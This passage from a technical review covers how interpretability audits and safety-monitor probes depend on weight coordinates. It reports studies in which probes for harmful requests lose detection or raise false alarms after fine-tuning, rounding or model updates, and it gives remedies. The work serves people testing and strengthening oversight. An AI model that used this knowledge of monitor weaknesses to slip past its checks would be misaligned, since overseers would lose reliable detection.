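For example, let a and b both be 1 for one head and 4 for another. The second head ranks higher because its S² is 8, while the first head's is 2. Rescaling the first head with c = 3 raises its S² to 9.11, so it now ranks higher, although both heads do the same thing as before. Kim proves that if no gradient is zero and each head can be rescaled separately, any ranking of the heads is possible for the same function.

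In 66 tests on layers of text classifiers, a median of one of the three highest-ranked heads stayed in the top three after rescaling. Kim then used the rankings to remove the 15 per cent of heads that seemed least important. In the most extreme of 14 cases, the rankings from two equivalent versions of a sentiment classifier differed on four of the 22 heads to remove. After removal, the stored version, which used the coordinates produced by training, had an accuracy of 50.92 per cent, close to guessing, while the rescaled version had 94.84 per cent. Following the stored version's ranking removed every head in the last layer, whereas following the rescaled version's ranking left two.

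That case used factors from 0.125 to 10. Even with factors between one half and two, classifier accuracy differed between versions by 17.89 percentage points on paraphrase recognition, but by less than one point on sentiment. Eight public models had a smaller natural imbalance, and balancing their paired matrices required factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Kim's results show how far gradient rankings can move, but not that rankings in ordinary models are usually wrong by that much.

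Gradients with respect to the input don't have this problem, because the function alone determines how the output responds to a changed pixel. Text needs more care because words can't vary continuously. Researchers usually take the gradient with respect to a token's vector instead, which is an activation whose coordinates change when someone rotates the residual stream.

Kim tests several remedies for weight gradients. One multiplies the size of each weight matrix by the size of its gradient, so that c cancels. Another balances the paired matrices before measuring anything. A third removes each head in turn and measures the effect on the output, which is slower but doesn't involve the head's coordinates. Under the rescalings tested, all three gave the same top heads in both versions. However, balancing guarantees only that the two versions agree, and the heads they agree on may still be the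 wrong ones to remove.

### Programs that read weights

An auditor might inspect a model without running it by training a second program, called a weight reader, to recognize the model's properties from its weights. In *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied such readers on very small networks that each store one picture. Each network takes a position in its picture and returns the brightness or colour there. The reader has to identify what the picture shows from the network's weights.

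One classifier used summary statistics of the weights to recognize six kinds of shape with 96.7 per cent accuracy. Reordering and rescaling the units left every picture intact but reduced the classifier's accuracy to 24.2 per cent. A classifier designed to ignore the order of the units fell from 96.7 to 20.0 per cent because it still depended on their scale. Another classifier used the network's output at 81 positions and scored 100 per cent on every version.

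The effect was smaller in a published reader that the team tested on 10,000 photographs. The networks storing these photographs use sine functions, so adding a full period to a unit's input does not change its output. Shifts of one period changed 7.3 per cent of the reader's answers but lowered its accuracy only from 57.8 to 57.6 per cent, because almost as many answers became right as became wrong. Shifts of three periods changed 22.0 per cent of the answers and lowered accuracy to 54.4 per cent. An auditor who compared only the accuracy figures would have missed most of the changes.

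An invariant reader isn't necessarily useful. For example, a program that always gives the same answer is invariant. Cha and colleagues put networks that store handwritten digits into a canonical form, then gave a reader all the activations, outgoing weights and output biases. It recognized 38.7 per cent of the digits. A second reader, which received the networks' outputs computed from those same numbers, recognized 81.5 per cent. The first reader had all the information it needed but did not learn to use it. The two readers also differed in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate a single cause.

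Language models that read weights may also answer the same question differently each time. The team gave two of them 60 networks and their equivalent versions, three times each. Both models were about 7 percentage points less accurate on the equivalent versions. But their repeated answers about identical weights disagreed in 13.3 and 16.7 per cent of pairs, compared with 15.7 and 20.9 per cent across versions. A test of whether the two sets of answers came from different distributions was inconclusive. Auditors who use a language model as an investigator need to repeat their questions in the same way before they can attribute a difference in its answers to the choice of coordinates.

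### Checks calibrated on one fixed model

A score that fails Karasan's criterion can still predict behaviour well for the weight file on which someone tested it. A company that never rotates its model can therefore calibrate a safety monitor on its one weight file and use it to catch harmful requests there. But it can't present the score as a property of the function, or assume that the same threshold means the same thing in another file.

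Lee and Kondor add that choosing one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) doesn't make its coordinates part of the information it represents. The monitor works because someone calibrated it, and that calibration is no longer valid when the checkpoint changes.

Software can change a model's weight file without anyone intending to change the model. The interpretability library TransformerLens has functions in its `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module that move normalization parameters into the next layer and centre the weights that write to the residual stream. Centring subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, so (3, 1) and (1, 3) become (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and their cosine similarity falls from 0.6 to −1. A model with LayerNorm gives the same predictions either way, because LayerNorm subtracts the average itself.

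TransformerLens can also centre the readout. According to *transformer lens.HookedTransformer*, this changes the token scores but not the log probabilities, so a threshold on a single token's score would need adjusting. The loading method that TransformerLens recommends in version 3.0 keeps the original weights by default, so two auditors who load the same public model in different ways may be measuring different activations.

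Compression can change the coordinates much more. QuaRot and SpinQuant rotate the residual stream before rounding, so an auditor has to convert a probe trained on the original model before using it on the compressed one.

Fine-tuning changes the function too. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and refusals on two models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, then applied the probes unchanged to updated versions of the models. Rounding the weights lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in 1.9 per cent of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA did so in 43 per cent, and fine-tuning a rounded model in 54 per cent. Probes for personal information were the most fragile and probes for refusals the least.

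New probes trained on the updated activations recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there but in a different direction. Duan also repaired the old probes without new labels by running the same prompts through both models and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. The repair met his standard in all 111 cases that needed one.

AUC can miss a serious failure in a monitor because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution and the threshold is set to flag 1 per cent of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the monitor flags about 15 per cent of harmless prompts, but AUC stays the same because the order of the scores hasn't changed.

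Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found failures of this kind in public models. They trained probes for harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, and kept the probes and thresholds fixed while replacing the model with its successor. In the worst case, replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version raised the false-positive rate from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent but lowered AUC by only 0.0058. Across 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. By Duan's criteria, which use AUC, none of them counted as a failure.

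The case where the rate fell is more worrying for safety. Between two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful prompts that the monitor caught dropped from 73.8 to 36.5 per cent, while AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. A general measure of similarity between the old and new activations was no better as a warning. It was 0.99 or higher at every layer for the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, even though that update roughly tripled the false-positive rate.

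In nine comparisons, Shire and Kim ran the new version on a stored set of harmless prompts and reset the threshold. This brought the false-positive rate to within 2 per cent of its target every time. The method needs no new labels, but it doesn't restore the detection rate. In the worst case above, the monitor caught 35.1 per cent of harmful prompts after this reset, compared with 39.6 per cent before the update.

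These updates show how long an auditor can rely on a check that is valid for one file. They don't isolate the effect of coordinates, because they changed the models' functions as well as their activations.

### What an auditor can do

The auditor should first state whether the claim is about one file of weights, the function it computes, or models trained in a certain way. If the claim is about the function, the auditor should then list the weight changes that the architecture allows at the point of measurement without changing that function. The symmetry results already give this list for attention heads. The auditor can then make several equivalent copies of the model, confirm that their outputs agree, and repeat the audit on each.

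Auditors can repeat an audit in new coordinates in two ways. The first is to convert a finished probe to the new coordinates. This should always give the same scores, so any difference means the software has a mistake. The second is to rerun the whole procedure on the new activations, with the same rules for choosing directions, penalties and thresholds. This tests whether the procedure depends on the coordinates, and only this test could have exposed the problem with parallel analysis.

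Kim recommends trying both mild and extreme changes and comparing the final decisions as well as the scores. If a decision changes only under extreme rescaling, the auditor may keep the method but must state the convention for choosing coordinates. If mild rescaling changes the decision, the method needs a canonical form or an invariant replacement. Cha and colleagues would add a comparison with a reader that uses only the network's outputs, to show whether examining the network's internals adds anything.

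For a monitor in use, the necessary work depends on what has happened to the model since calibration.

| Change to the model | Linear probe | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | keep | keep |
| Known, exact change of coordinates | convert | keep |
| Rounding without a rotation | keep, but test | measure the error rates again |
| Fine-tuning or a new version | test, then realign or refit if necessary | set again |

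An auditor still needs the last column after realigning a probe. When Shire and Kim realigned their probes with one common kind of map and kept the old thresholds, the ranking of prompts was preserved, but the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case. An auditor also needs labelled harmful prompts to check whether detection has fallen, because harmless prompts reveal only false alarms. None of these checks is reliable if someone can alter the weights after calibration.

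The best way to protect a claim about the function is to report an invariant that also predicts something. This still gives no guarantee on untested inputs. A compact proof does, and its bound holds even if the explanation behind it is wrong.

### From small models to safety monitors

The mathematics carries over to models of any size that have the same symmetries. A rotation that leaves a small model's outputs unchanged has an exact counterpart in a large one, and the effect of shuffling coordinates depends on the axes in both. The measured error rates don't carry over in the same way. Karasan's largest model has 1.7 billion parameters, Kim's has 1.1 billion, and Cain and Cha and colleagues used far smaller networks. The tasks in these studies were finding evidence, classifying text and recognizing pictures, none of which is a safety task.

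The studies of monitors are closer to real audits because they used harmful prompts and models of up to 9 billion parameters, but they tested ordinary updates instead of exact changes of coordinates. Most of their probes were linear, although Shire and Kim found the same kind of failure with a small nonlinear probe. All the probes read the whole activation vector, so the results provide little evidence about audits that depend on single units or counts of components. Duan's reassuring result for rounding doesn't cover every kind of compression, since his list doesn't include methods that rotate the residual stream.

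None of these studies refits a safety monitor on exactly equivalent copies of one model and counts how many harmful prompts change from caught to missed. This experiment would take few resources on an open model, because Karasan's rotations and Duan's probes both apply to the residual stream. The number may well be small for linear probes with a mild penalty, but a large number is more likely for methods that standardize each coordinate, search for single units or compare against shuffled data.
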